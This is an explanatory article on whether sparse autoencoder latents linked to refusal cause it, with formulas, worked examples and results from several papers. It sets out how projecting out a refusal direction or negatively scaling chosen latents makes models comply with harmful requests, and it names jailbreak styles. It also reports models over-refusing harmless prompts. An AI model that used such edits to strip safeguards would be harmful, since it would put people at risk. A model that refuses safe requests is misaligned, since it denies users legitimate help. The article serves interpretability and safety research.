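# Do sparse autoencoder latents linked to refusal cause refusal? Evidence from ablation and steering

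## What are refusal latents, and why is correlation not enough?

A chat model refuses when it declines a request, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Developers add this behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training the model further after it has learned from general text, so that it answers ordinary requests and turns down harmful ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's internal activity into units called latents, and a refusal latent is one that tends to be active when the model refuses. Researchers have found many refusal latents, but a latent can be active during refusals without causing them. Testing whether it causes them requires changing the latent and observing what the model then does.

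Refusal training fails in two ways. In a jailbreak, a prompt gets the model to comply with a harmful request, for example by presenting it as fiction, appending an algorithmically optimised string, or approaching the harmful point gradually over several turns. In over-refusal, the model refuses a harmless request. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both failures in Microsoft's small chat model Phi-3 Mini before intervening on its internals. On WildGuard, a test set that includes disguised requests, the model refused 58% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the safe ones. On XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words (such as "How can I kill a Python process?"), it refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts and 21.6% of the safe ones, which suggests that wording alone has some influence on refusal.

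### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

Chat models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in. After the last layer, the vector at the end of the prompt determines the first token of the reply. A reply that starts with "I" is often a refusal ("I cannot help..."), while one that starts with "Here" probably complies.

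Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret, because one entry may respond to several unrelated concepts and one concept may spread over many entries. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary, in the hope that each unit stands for one thing. These units are the latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the standard equations, which for an activation $h$ come to:

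$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns $h$ into a list $z$ with one number per latent, and the function $f$ sets most of those numbers to zero. Some SAEs do this by keeping only the $k$ largest values, others by discarding every value below a learned threshold. The second equation is the decoder, which builds an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original vector. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_j$ of one latent, so the whole activation comes apart as

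$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j + e$$

where $e = h - \hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error, the part that the SAE fails to reproduce.

The SAE that O'Brien and colleagues trained on Phi-3 Mini has 24,576 latents, of which 32 can be active at any one token. Its reconstruction error $e$ is small but affects the model's performance. When they ran the model on the reconstruction with no other change, its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. The SAE's latents cannot capture any part of the refusal mechanism that lies in $e$.

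An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, and neither goal depends on what the model does next. A latent can therefore represent a pattern that is present in the activations but that no later layer uses. For this reason, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, class SAEs as correlational and rely on other methods to link their latents to behaviour. A latent's label doesn't show whether the model uses it either. Usually a language model writes the label from the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels described those texts well but failed to predict what happened when someone amplified the latent.

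### One direction for refusal

Much of the SAE work on refusal starts from a result that did not need an SAE at all. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the residual stream over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

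The vector $r$ is the refusal direction, and $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length one. To remove it from an activation, they projected it out:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

The dot product $\hat{r} \cdot h$ measures how far the activation extends along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that much. In two dimensions, with $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$ but is otherwise unchanged. They applied the formula at every layer and token position so that no layer could write the direction back in. For the opposite test, they added $r$ to the activations of harmless prompts.

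Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. Their measurements were fairly crude by later standards, since they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases and judged safety with a classifier, Llama Guard. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) object that a reply without a stock phrase is not always a real answer, and that Llama Guard often gives incoherent text a low risk score. These objections have not overturned the main finding, and Yeo and colleagues treat removal of the direction as the upper bound that latent-based methods try to approach.

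A difference of averages captures everything that differs, on average, between harmful and harmless prompts, including their subjects, their wording and whether the model refuses them. One vector combines all of these differences, which is why Yeo and colleagues say that it gives limited insight into how refusal works.

Later results gave more reason to look for separate parts of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness, read at the end of the user's instruction, from a direction for refusal, read at the tokens that follow. Under a jailbreak, the model could still represent a request as harmful while the refusal disappeared.

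Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, then computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, among them hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the categories unrelated to safety. Yet adding any one of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. So researchers can use a direction to control refusal and still learn little from it about what refusal consists of. SAEs looked like the natural next tool because they break a vector into many decoder directions that researchers can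 study one at a time.

### Why a latent can fire on refusals without causing them

The simplest way to find candidate latents is to compare how often they fire. Joad and colleagues take the prompts that are harmful and that the model refused, take the prompts that are harmless and that the model answered, and compute for each latent $j$

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{harmful, refused}) - f_j(\text{harmless, answered})$$

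where $f_j$ is the share of prompts on which the latent is active. A latent that fires on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second scores 0.8. Notice, though, that the groups differ in two respects at once, the harmfulness of the prompt and the model's response to it. A latent that merely detects harm can score as high as one that produces the refusal. Joad and colleagues reduce the problem by reading the activations at the token just before the reply, where they take the model to be committing itself to a response, and they leave it to future work to disentangle latents that depend on the input from those that drive the output.

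A latent's high score may reflect the topic of the prompts. Refused prompts are mostly about a few subjects, such as weapons, drugs and hacking. A latent for explosives will fire on most refused questions about bombs, but presumably also on an essay about quarrying. Yeo and colleagues use pairs of instructions, such as one asking for the steps to build a bomb and one asking for the steps to build a cake. Changing that one word changes the subject, the harmfulness and the response together, so the contrast alone can't show which of these a latent tracks. A latent that responds to harmful content in the prompt is a harm latent. It may still contribute to refusal as an earlier trigger, but its firing pattern doesn't show whether it does.

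Wording is a shallower cue than topic. A latent for the word "kill" will fire on many refused prompts and also on the question about the Python process. Mueller and colleagues use refusal as their opening example of why this matters. A model might refuse because of an underlying concept of toxicity, or because of something that often accompanies it, such as the mention of a demographic group. In the first case, the refusal is much more likely to carry over safely to new prompts.

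Finally, a latent's activation may be a by-product of the refusal. Once a model has written "I cannot", the text contains an apology, and latents for apologetic or formal prose can activate on it. O'Brien and colleagues drew their candidates from this kind of text, listing the 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of one refusal of a request for weapon-making instructions. They then clamped each latent in turn, fixing it at a chosen value whatever the input. Only 13 of the 52 raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts above the unmodified model's, four of them by about half a percentage point. One of the other 39 made the model talk about Western philosophy.

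This mismatch also occurs outside refusal. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes latents that mostly capture patterns in the input from latents that mostly affect the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the coefficients assigned to latents were a median of 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of steering along them, and the sign was wrong for 21% to 50% of the pairs, depending on the group.

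### Mediation, necessity and sufficiency

The causal vocabulary in this field comes from statistics. Scurvy, an example in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), illustrates it. Sailors who eat oranges do not get scurvy, because oranges contain vitamin C. The vitamin mediates the effect, meaning that the food affects the disease through it. To check this, one would change the food while holding vitamin C intake fixed. If the food then makes no difference, its whole effect ran through the vitamin.

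Vitamin C is necessary for oranges to protect sailors from scurvy if sailors who eat oranges stripped of it still fall ill. It is sufficient if a vitamin C pill protects sailors who eat no oranges. Oranges are also sour, so sourness would correlate with the sailors' health just as well as vitamin C does, but vinegar is sour too and does not prevent scurvy.

For refusal, the prompt takes the place of the food, the latent that of the vitamin, and the refusal that of the protection. Mueller and colleagues define the quantity to measure, the indirect effect, as

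$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of refusing, $z_1$ is the latent's natural value, and $z_2$ is a value that the experimenter imposes. The word "do" means that the experimenter sets the latent's value, whereas a correlational study would look for prompts on which the latent happens to have that value. If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.30 after the experimenter sets the latent to zero, the indirect effect is 0.65.

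A small ablation effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because a latent that seems unnecessary may just have a backup. Che and Li (2026) point out in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that when several components of a model carry the same information, removing one can leave the behaviour intact. Similarly, a sailor who gets vitamin C from both oranges and cabbage stays healthy when the oranges run out, even though the oranges had been supplying some of it.

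Tests of sufficiency can also mislead if an experimenter pushes a latent far beyond the values it reaches on real prompts, because the model may then respond through pathways it does not ordinarily use. Che and Li therefore distinguish four claims. A latent can be associated with a behaviour; it can control the behaviour, meaning that changing the latent changes the behaviour; its natural values can be enough to produce the behaviour; and the model can use the latent when it produces the behaviour without intervention. For the last two claims, they accept only evidence from values observed on natural inputs. Their main case is a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on names unfamiliar to the model. Pushing this latent hard makes the model decline to answer questions about people or films, but setting it to a value within its natural range changes almost nothing. Declining to answer because a name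 is unfamiliar is a different behaviour from refusing a harmful request, but the problem with extreme values applies to both.

Papers in this literature sometimes use "mediates" in a looser sense than the strict one. O'Brien and colleagues take what they call a pragmatic view, that a latent mediates a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour. In Che and Li's terms, that is control. Under this definition, a latent that never activates on harmful prompts but forces a refusal when clamped to a high enough value would count as a mediator. It would not count under the strict definition, because none of the prompt's effect passes through it. Yeo and colleagues write of latents that "causally mediate" refusal, and their working test is similarly that raising or lowering a set of latents should make the model refuse more or less. Joad and colleagues are more cautious, and say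 that their own interventions on refusal directions test whether a direction is relevant but do not establish mediation.

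## How is a latent removed or amplified, and what does each test show?

To change a latent, an experimenter runs the SAE's encoder on the residual stream at one layer, replaces the latent's activation with a new number, and decodes the edited activations. The model's later layers then run on the decoded vector. The choice of number largely determines what the experimenter can infer from a change in refusal.

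### Four formulas

If the experimenter changes latent $j$ of an activation $h$ from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ and leaves the other latents and the reconstruction error alone, the result is

$$h' = h + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$$

So all of these interventions move the activation along the latent's decoder direction, and they differ only in how far. Four are common:

- Zero ablation sets the latent to 0, which gives $h' = h - z_j d_j$.
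- Clamping sets it to a constant $c$, which gives $h' = h + (c - z_j)\,d_j$.
- Scaling multiplies it by a constant $s$, which may be negative, and gives $h' = h + (s - 1)\,z_j d_j$.
- Addition adds a fixed amount $a$ of the decoder direction, which gives $h' = h + a\,d_j$.

For a whole set $S$ of latents, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, write zero ablation (without the bias terms) as

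$$\tilde{h} = W_{\text{dec}}(z \odot \mathbf{1}_{S'}) + (h - W_{\text{dec}}z)$$

where the mask $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ is 0 for each latent in $S$ and 1 for all the others. The second bracket is the reconstruction error, which they add back. Without it, the later layers would receive the SAE's approximation of the activation, and a change in behaviour might come from the approximation and not from the missing latents. The approximation can be quite rough. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from the company Anthropic, and guarantee only that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations. O'Brien and colleagues treat the error as optional in their formula but include it in their main experiments.

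A small example shows how the interventions differ. Let $h = (3, 2)$, with decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, activations 2.5 and 1.5, no bias, and a reconstruction error of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Changing only the first latent gives:

| Intervention | New activation of the first latent | Resulting vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | (3, 2) |
| Zero ablation | 0 | (0.5, 2) |
| Clamping to 12 | 12 | (12.5, 2) |
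| Scaling by −3 | −7.5 | (−7, 2) |
| Adding 4 | 6.5 | (7, 2) |
| Projecting out the direction (1, 0) | does not apply | (0, 2) |

The last row shows the method that Arditi and colleagues used on the refusal direction. It removes everything along the direction, whereas zeroing the latent leaves 0.5, because that part is in the error. If the later layers respond to the first coordinate, 0.5 may be enough to keep the model refusing. Dropping the error as well would give $(0, 1.5)$. This removes the 0.5 but also changes the second coordinate, which the experiment was supposed to leave unchanged.

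Real SAEs have more latents than the residual stream has dimensions, so their decoder directions overlap. Zeroing one latent therefore also leaves behind whatever other active latents contribute along its direction. Suppose the second latent's direction were $(0.6, 0.8)$. At an activation of 1.5, it would contribute 0.9 to the first coordinate. Zeroing the first latent would leave that contribution in place, while projecting out $(1, 0)$ would remove it. For both reasons, if the model still refuses after a latent is zeroed, the refusal may still depend on that latent's direction.

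### Removal, reversal and amplification

Setting a latent to zero tests whether it is necessary for refusal. If a model refuses a request but answers it once the latent is zeroed, its refusal of that request depended on the latent. If the model still refuses, that is weaker evidence that the latent plays no role, since another mechanism may produce the refusal in its absence.

Negative scaling reverses a latent's signal, which is a larger change than removing it. In the example, zeroing the latent moves the vector by 2.5, while scaling it by −3 moves the vector by 10 and leaves the latent at −7.5. Many encoders, including those of Templeton and colleagues, cannot output a negative activation, so no prompt would produce this state. If several latents push the model towards refusal along similar directions, reversing one of them can cancel the contributions of the others. The model may then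 comply even though it would still have refused with that latent set to zero.

Yeo and colleagues test their latents on harmful requests by multiplying them by a negative constant. If refusal falls, this shows that the latents' decoder directions control refusal. To show that the latents are necessary for refusal, one would also have to set them to zero, as Prakash and colleagues (a largely overlapping team) did on the same two models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

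Clamping a latent to a high value tests sufficiency. If the model then refuses a harmless question it would otherwise answer, raising the latent was enough to produce a refusal. This shows sufficiency only at the value tested. A large change along almost any direction may also disturb the model, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of clamping randomly chosen latents.

Addition is a similar test to clamping but doesn't use the encoder. On a token where the latent is already at 2.5, clamping it to 4 moves the vector by 1.5, while adding 4 moves it by 4. Where the latent is at zero, both methods give the same vector. Clamping also sets the latent to the same value on every token, while addition shifts it by the same amount on every token and so preserves its variation. Results differ in published comparisons of which method steers better.

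These differences matter most on harmless prompts, where a refusal latent is usually inactive. Take a prompt with the same error and the same second latent, but with the first latent at zero, so that $h = (0.5, 2)$. Zero ablation and scaling both leave $h$ unchanged, because the first latent is already zero and any multiple of zero is zero. Clamping to 12 gives $(12.5, 2)$, and adding 4 gives $(4.5, 2)$. When Yeo and colleagues tried to make their models refuse harmless instructions, the refusal latents had little or no activation, so scaling had little effect, and they set the activations directly instead.

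Zeroing a latent that is already inactive changes nothing, which matters when interpreting tests of side effects. If a model's mathematics score stays the same after an experimenter zeroes its refusal latents, the latents may have been inactive throughout the test. The result is useful to anyone who wants an intervention without side effects, but it doesn't show what the latents do when they are active. Clamping the latents to a high value changes the activation vector on every input, so it can affect the score even when the latents would otherwise be inactive.

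A latent that is inactive in the unmodified model can also become active in the edited one. Prakash and colleagues zeroed latents in many layers at once and found that removing some in early layers activated previously inactive latents in later layers. The model complied only after they zeroed some of these too. So an experimenter can't always rule out a latent just because it was inactive on the original prompt.

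### How clamping began at Anthropic

The refusal studies took clamping from work that was mostly about other topics. Templeton and colleagues had trained SAEs, the largest with about 34 million latents, and wanted to check their interpretations of the latents. Reading the texts on which a latent fired could not show whether they were right, so they set latents to artificially high or low values while the model was running. They acknowledge that others had already tested networks by changing internal activations, but O'Brien and colleagues cite the Templeton paper for the approach they apply to refusal.

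The best-known example is a latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers clamped it to ten times its highest recorded activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. A latent for errors in code is more relevant to refusal because the researchers changed its activation in both directions. When they clamped it high on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a real bug, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. A negative clamp reverses the latent instead of removing it, so this test doesn't show what would have happened if the latent had been absent. It does show that the latent affects the model's output and doesn't just respond to errors.

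They clamped the latent at every token position, for every input, and left the reconstruction error unchanged. They set the clamped value as a multiple of the latent's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and mostly tried multiples between −10 and 10. Interesting results typically required values outside the latent's range on that data. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

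Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such high values because a concept normally activates several related latents together, and they changed only one. This seems plausible, but the high values still leave their results open to Che and Li's objection about values that never occur naturally. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the original experiments as qualitative, and they are best read as showing that latents can control behaviour, not as measuring how much the unmodified model relies on those latents.

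Clamp values from different papers are not comparable. O'Brien and colleagues give theirs as raw activations, and found in preliminary trials that Phi-3 Mini's output mostly began to change above 10. Clamping a latent to a raw activation of 10 may be a very different intervention from clamping it to ten times its recorded maximum. Readers need the latent's natural range to tell whether a clamp value is ordinary or extreme.

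### Layers and token positions

Researchers often choose a layer for reasons that have little to do with refusal. O'Brien and colleagues trained SAEs on every sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and picked layer 6 because its SAE had by far the lowest training loss, though they did not investigate why. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude because they expected to find abstract concepts there. A latent found at one layer may therefore be an early input to refusal, part of the mechanism that produces it, or something in between, and intervening at a single layer does not show which.

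The number of layers a test covers also affects how to interpret its result. Arditi and colleagues projected out the refusal direction at every layer, while Yeo and colleagues intervened only at the layers that contain their chosen latents. If projection suppresses refusal more completely, the latents may miss part of the mechanism, or projection may have a larger effect because it acts in more places. But ablating latents at every layer can damage the output. Prakash and colleagues left the earliest layers out of their search because the latents there mostly encode grammar, and ablating them ruined the text.

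Chat models wrap each request in special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal latents are most active on the closing tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. When they deleted those tokens, refusal fell sharply, but they attributed the fall to the unfamiliar prompt format rather than to the loss of the latents' activity there. They then measured the latents directly and found much lower activations without the closing tokens. An intervention can change behaviour simply by giving the model an input unlike those it was trained on.

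Activations on the token that opens every sequence are abnormally large. This token comes before any harmful content, so a latent that scores highly on it is probably picking up noise. Yeo and colleagues exclude the token.

An experimenter can change a latent only on the prompt or on the reply as well. Changing it on the prompt tests whether its activity there affects the model's initial refusal. Changing it on every generated token also tests whether it keeps a refusal going after the first words. Yeo and colleagues do both because they found that intervening on the prompt alone has less effect. Their results therefore combine a latent's effects on starting and continuing a refusal.

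### Indirect effects and frozen latents

An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents per layer, and measuring each one's indirect effect exactly means running the model again for every active latent at every position. Researchers therefore often use an estimate called attribution to narrow the list first:

$$\text{attribution}_j = z_j\,(d_j \cdot \nabla_h m)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h m$ is the rate at which the measured behaviour $m$ changes as the activation $h$ changes. If $m$ rises by 0.2 for each unit along $d_1$, and the first latent is at 2.5, its attribution is $0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$, so zeroing it should lower $m$ by about 0.5. This estimate assumes that the effect is linear, which may not hold for large changes in the activation.

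Templeton and colleagues compared attribution estimates with real ablations on two unfinished sentences. In one, John says he wants to be alone, and the model must choose between "sad" and "happy" to describe how he feels. The other asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The true ablation effect correlated at about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with the latent's activation. In the Bryant example, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, and a latent for his team, the Lakers, had a large effect although it ranked 70th by activation. The comparison covers only two prompts, and the researchers call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is direct evidence that a strongly active latent may matter little to the output. They also found attribution useful for identifying latents that contribute to Claude's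 refusals.

Yeo and colleagues use a more careful version that averages the gradient at several points between the latent's natural value and a replacement value. The replacement usually comes from a matched harmless prompt, which has to be about as long as the harmful one. To avoid this restriction, they take the replacement from the same harmful prompt after projecting out the refusal direction. A latent then scores well if it accounts for the effect of removing that direction, so any part of refusal that the direction misses will be hard to find this way.

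Indirect effects are harder to interpret when latents influence one another. If a harm latent in an early layer activates a refusal latent in a later one, changing the harm latent will change both. Experimenters can separate the two contributions by freezing, which means changing one set of latents while holding the other at its values from the unmodified run. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.95, and zeroing a harm latent lowers this to 0.40. If zeroing it with the refusal latent frozen lowers the probability only to 0.90, then most of the harm latent's effect passed through the refusal latent.

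Yeo and colleagues compared latents that they had found for every category of harmful request with latents specific to some categories by freezing each group at its original values while they changed the other. But freezing latents does not freeze the reconstruction error at later layers, so some of the influence can still pass through that error unless the experimenter holds it constant too.

### Scoring the replies

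All of these tests need a measure of refusal. The one that takes the least compute is the probability that the reply begins with "I". It suits attribution because it is a single number with a gradient, and Arditi and colleagues observed that it tracks the success of jailbreaks well. Prakash and colleagues use it to shorten their list of latents, keeping only those whose removal changes the probability enough.

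The first token is only a proxy for refusal, which is a property of the whole reply. A model can begin with "I" and go on to help, or refuse with a sentence that begins "Unfortunately". A latent may also affect the first word for reasons unrelated to safety. When Yeo and colleagues ranked Gemma's latents by a first-token measure alone, the top ones often concerned creativity or programming syntax, and intervening on them had little effect on refusal. Templeton and colleagues had a similar problem with the Bryant sentence. With some comparison words, their ranking brought up latents for trivia and geography in general, which may only have steered the model towards naming a city. Yeo and colleagues therefore use the first token to search for latents and full replies to test them.

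Researchers score a full reply with phrase matching, a safety classifier such as Llama Guard, or a harmful-response judge such as the HarmBench benchmark's classifier, which checks whether the reply carries out the harmful request. The three methods give the same result for a plain refusal or a full harmful answer, but their results can differ widely for replies from a damaged model.

In an appendix, Yeo and colleagues changed Llama's latents enough to make the model unstable, then examined its replies to harmful requests. One reply repeated a common word over and over. Another gave ordinary advice about starting a small business and ignored the illegal part of the question. A third was a list of nearly identical entries. Phrase matching and Llama Guard both counted these replies as successful jailbreaks, but the HarmBench classifier did not.

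Their account of Llama Guard is inconsistent. They write in the main text that it often gives incoherent text a low risk score, but in the appendix that it often flags nonsense as unsafe. Prakash and colleagues report that an earlier version labelled some degenerate replies safe. The classifier may be erratic on incoherent text. The two errors would distort a result in opposite directions, because a low risk score would hide the damage to the model, while an unsafe label would make a broken model look compliant.

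The table shows how each method should classify the first three kinds of reply, and what Yeo and colleagues report for the last two.

| Reply to a harmful request | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock phrase | Refusal | Safe | Not harmful |
| Refusal in unusual words | Compliance | Safe | Not harmful |
| Harmful answer | Compliance | Unsafe | Harmful |
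| One word repeated | Compliance | Inconsistent | Not harmful |
| Harmless advice that misses the point | Compliance | Unsafe | Not harmful |

The HarmBench classifier does best here, but it labels refusals and broken text the same way. This suits experiments that weaken refusal, because broken text does not count as a success. It can mislead in experiments that strengthen refusal. If clamping a latent upward reduces harmful answers, the model may have refused more often, or it may have stopped producing meaningful text. Prakash and colleagues define attack success as the share of replies that are not refusals but measure it with a classifier for harmful answers, so their measure also fails to separate refusals from broken text. Experimenters need a separate score for refusal and some check on coherence. Yeo and colleagues check coherence by measuring how well the edited model still predicts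 ordinary text, and they also test its reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues score refusal directly. For WildGuard, they use a small language model that the benchmark's makers fine-tuned to label refusals. For XSTest, they ask GPT-4o to sort replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, then count partial refusals as full ones. Counting partial refusals this way makes the model look more restrictive than it is on safe prompts, where the user may have received most of an answer, and safer than it is on unsafe prompts, where a reply that first declines and then answers still counts as a refusal.

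## Are the latents that fire on refusals the ones that control them?

The latents that fire when a model refuses are often not the ones that control refusal. Researchers choose which latents to test before they intervene, and the obvious choice is those that fire on refusals. In comparisons of selection methods, intervening on latents chosen by activity alone either had little effect on refusal or damaged the model's other abilities.

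### Four ways to choose candidates

The simplest method takes the latents that are active on a refused prompt. O'Brien and colleagues started this way, then clamped each candidate and found that most did not raise refusal. Prakash and colleagues later tested this activity criterion alone on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each harmful prompt, they zeroed every latent active on at least $k$ tokens, using different values of $k$. The harmful compliance rate reached at most 10% on Gemma and 7% on Llama, compared with 33% and 70% for latents from their own search, which starts with those close to the refusal direction. The Llama figure may reflect no effect, because they list 71 successes for the unmodified model, which would be about 8% if that is a count out of their 861 prompts. Prakash and colleagues did not repeat the clamping step, so their result is evidence against selecting latents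 by activity alone, not against the latents that O'Brien and colleagues finally used.

Activation difference is a little more selective. It subtracts a latent's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones and keeps the latents with the largest differences. Closeness to the refusal direction ranks latents by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions and the refusal direction, without using their activations. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's output would change if a latent took a different value.

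These methods can disagree completely. Take three latents with invented numbers:

| | Latent for weapons | Latent for refusing | Inactive latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation on harmful prompts | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean activation on harmless prompts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in refusal probability per unit of activation | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Score by activation difference | **30** | 5 | 0 |
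| Score by closeness to the refusal direction | 0.02 | 0.25 | **0.30** |
| Score by attribution | 0.03 | **0.40** | 0 |

Ranking latents by activation difference puts the weapons latent first because its activations are large, although they barely affect refusal. Ranking by closeness puts the inactive latent first because it ignores whether a latent ever fires. Attribution multiplies the difference in activation by the latent's effect on the output, so a latent scores well only if both are large. Counting how often latents fire, as Joad and colleagues do, would stop large activations from dominating the ranking, but a weapons latent that fired on most harmful prompts would still score highly.

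### How attribution patching estimates an indirect effect

Attribution patching extends the estimate that Templeton and colleagues tested, which covers setting a latent to zero, to any replacement value $z_j'$. If $m$ is the probability of refusal and $z_j$ is the latent's natural value, the indirect effect, here the fall in $m$, is approximately:

$$\text{IE}_j \approx (z_j - z_j')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}$$

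Two forward passes give the natural and replacement values, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all the latents at once, so the compute needed hardly depends on the number of latents.

The formula treats $m$ as a straight line, which is a poor approximation when the model is already almost certain to refuse. Suppose a single latent controls refusal through the curve

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2z - 4)}}$$

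When the latent is at its natural value of 4, the probability of refusal is 0.98. Setting the latent to 0 lowers the probability to 0.02, so the true effect of removing it is 0.96. But the curve is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of 0.035. Multiplying the latent's value by this slope gives an estimate of $4 \times 0.035 = 0.14$, so a latent that fully controls the refusal would look unimportant.

The averaged version that Yeo and colleagues use, called integrated gradients, reduces this problem by taking the slope at $N$ points:

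$$\text{IE}_j \approx (z_j - z_j')\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z' + \frac{k}{N}(z - z')}$$

With ten points, the estimate in the example is 0.96, the same as the true effect to two decimal places. The formula also changes all the latents in a layer together, so it can detect two latents that compensate for each other. The slope at their natural values might be close to zero for both, because changing either one slightly would make no difference while the other was still active.

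A latent that affects the opening word for a reason unrelated to refusal will still score well on a first-token measure, even after averaging.

### A comparison on Gemma and Llama

Yeo and colleagues compared activation difference, closeness and attribution patching with their own method, which combines closeness and attribution. The combined method takes the few latents closest to the refusal direction at every layer, ranks these by attribution patching, and keeps a short list from all layers. The first step is meant to exclude latents that affect only the opening word of the response. Taking candidates from every layer keeps early-layer latents that may influence refusal indirectly. When they ranked latents across the whole model by closeness alone, the ranking probably favoured layers near the one the direction came from.

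Even the chosen latents are not very close to the refusal direction. On a set of harmful questions sorted by category, the average cosine similarity to that direction was 0.23 for the latents that Yeo and colleagues identify with refusal and 0.19 for those they identify with harm. Two random directions in models of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.23 is well above chance. But at 0.23, about 5% of the latent vector's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the refusal direction. Most of what such a latent adds to the residual stream is in other directions, which may be one reason that changing it has side effects.

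For the main test, Yeo and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks of harmful requests (JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench). They multiplied the chosen latents' activations by a negative constant and used the HarmBench classifier to count harmful answers. The combined method weakened refusal on both models. Closeness alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, and attribution patching alone largely underperformed. The simpler methods generally did better on Llama than on Gemma, which they attribute to the type of SAE. Llama's SAE keeps a fixed number of latents at each token, while Gemma's uses a threshold. If they are right, the ranking of selection methods may depend on the SAE as well as the model.

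They also measured how each intervention affected ordinary abilities. The first table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

| Intervention | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, ARC | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 73.7 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Refusal direction projected out | 59.8 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Latents by closeness | 57.6 | 72.1 | 84.3 | 77.8 |
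| Latents by activation difference | 23.2 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| Latents by attribution patching | 60.0 | 73.8 | 85.5 | 79.2 |
| Latents by the combined method | 60.1 | 72.9 | 84.2 | 77.6 |

The second table gives cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Yeo and colleagues measured it on 1,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and 1,000 from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For Alpaca, they used replies generated by the model itself.

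| Intervention | Gemma, Alpaca | Gemma, Pile | Llama, Alpaca | Llama, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.291 | 2.852 | 0.145 | 1.840 |
| Refusal direction projected out | 0.337 | 2.944 | 0.150 | 1.869 |
| Latents by closeness | 0.321 | 2.940 | 0.215 | 1.990 |
| Latents by activation difference | 1.012 | 4.322 | 0.251 | 1.998 |
| Latents by attribution patching | 0.353 | 2.916 | 0.219 | 1.980 |
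| Latents by the combined method | 0.310 | 2.891 | 0.224 | 1.960 |

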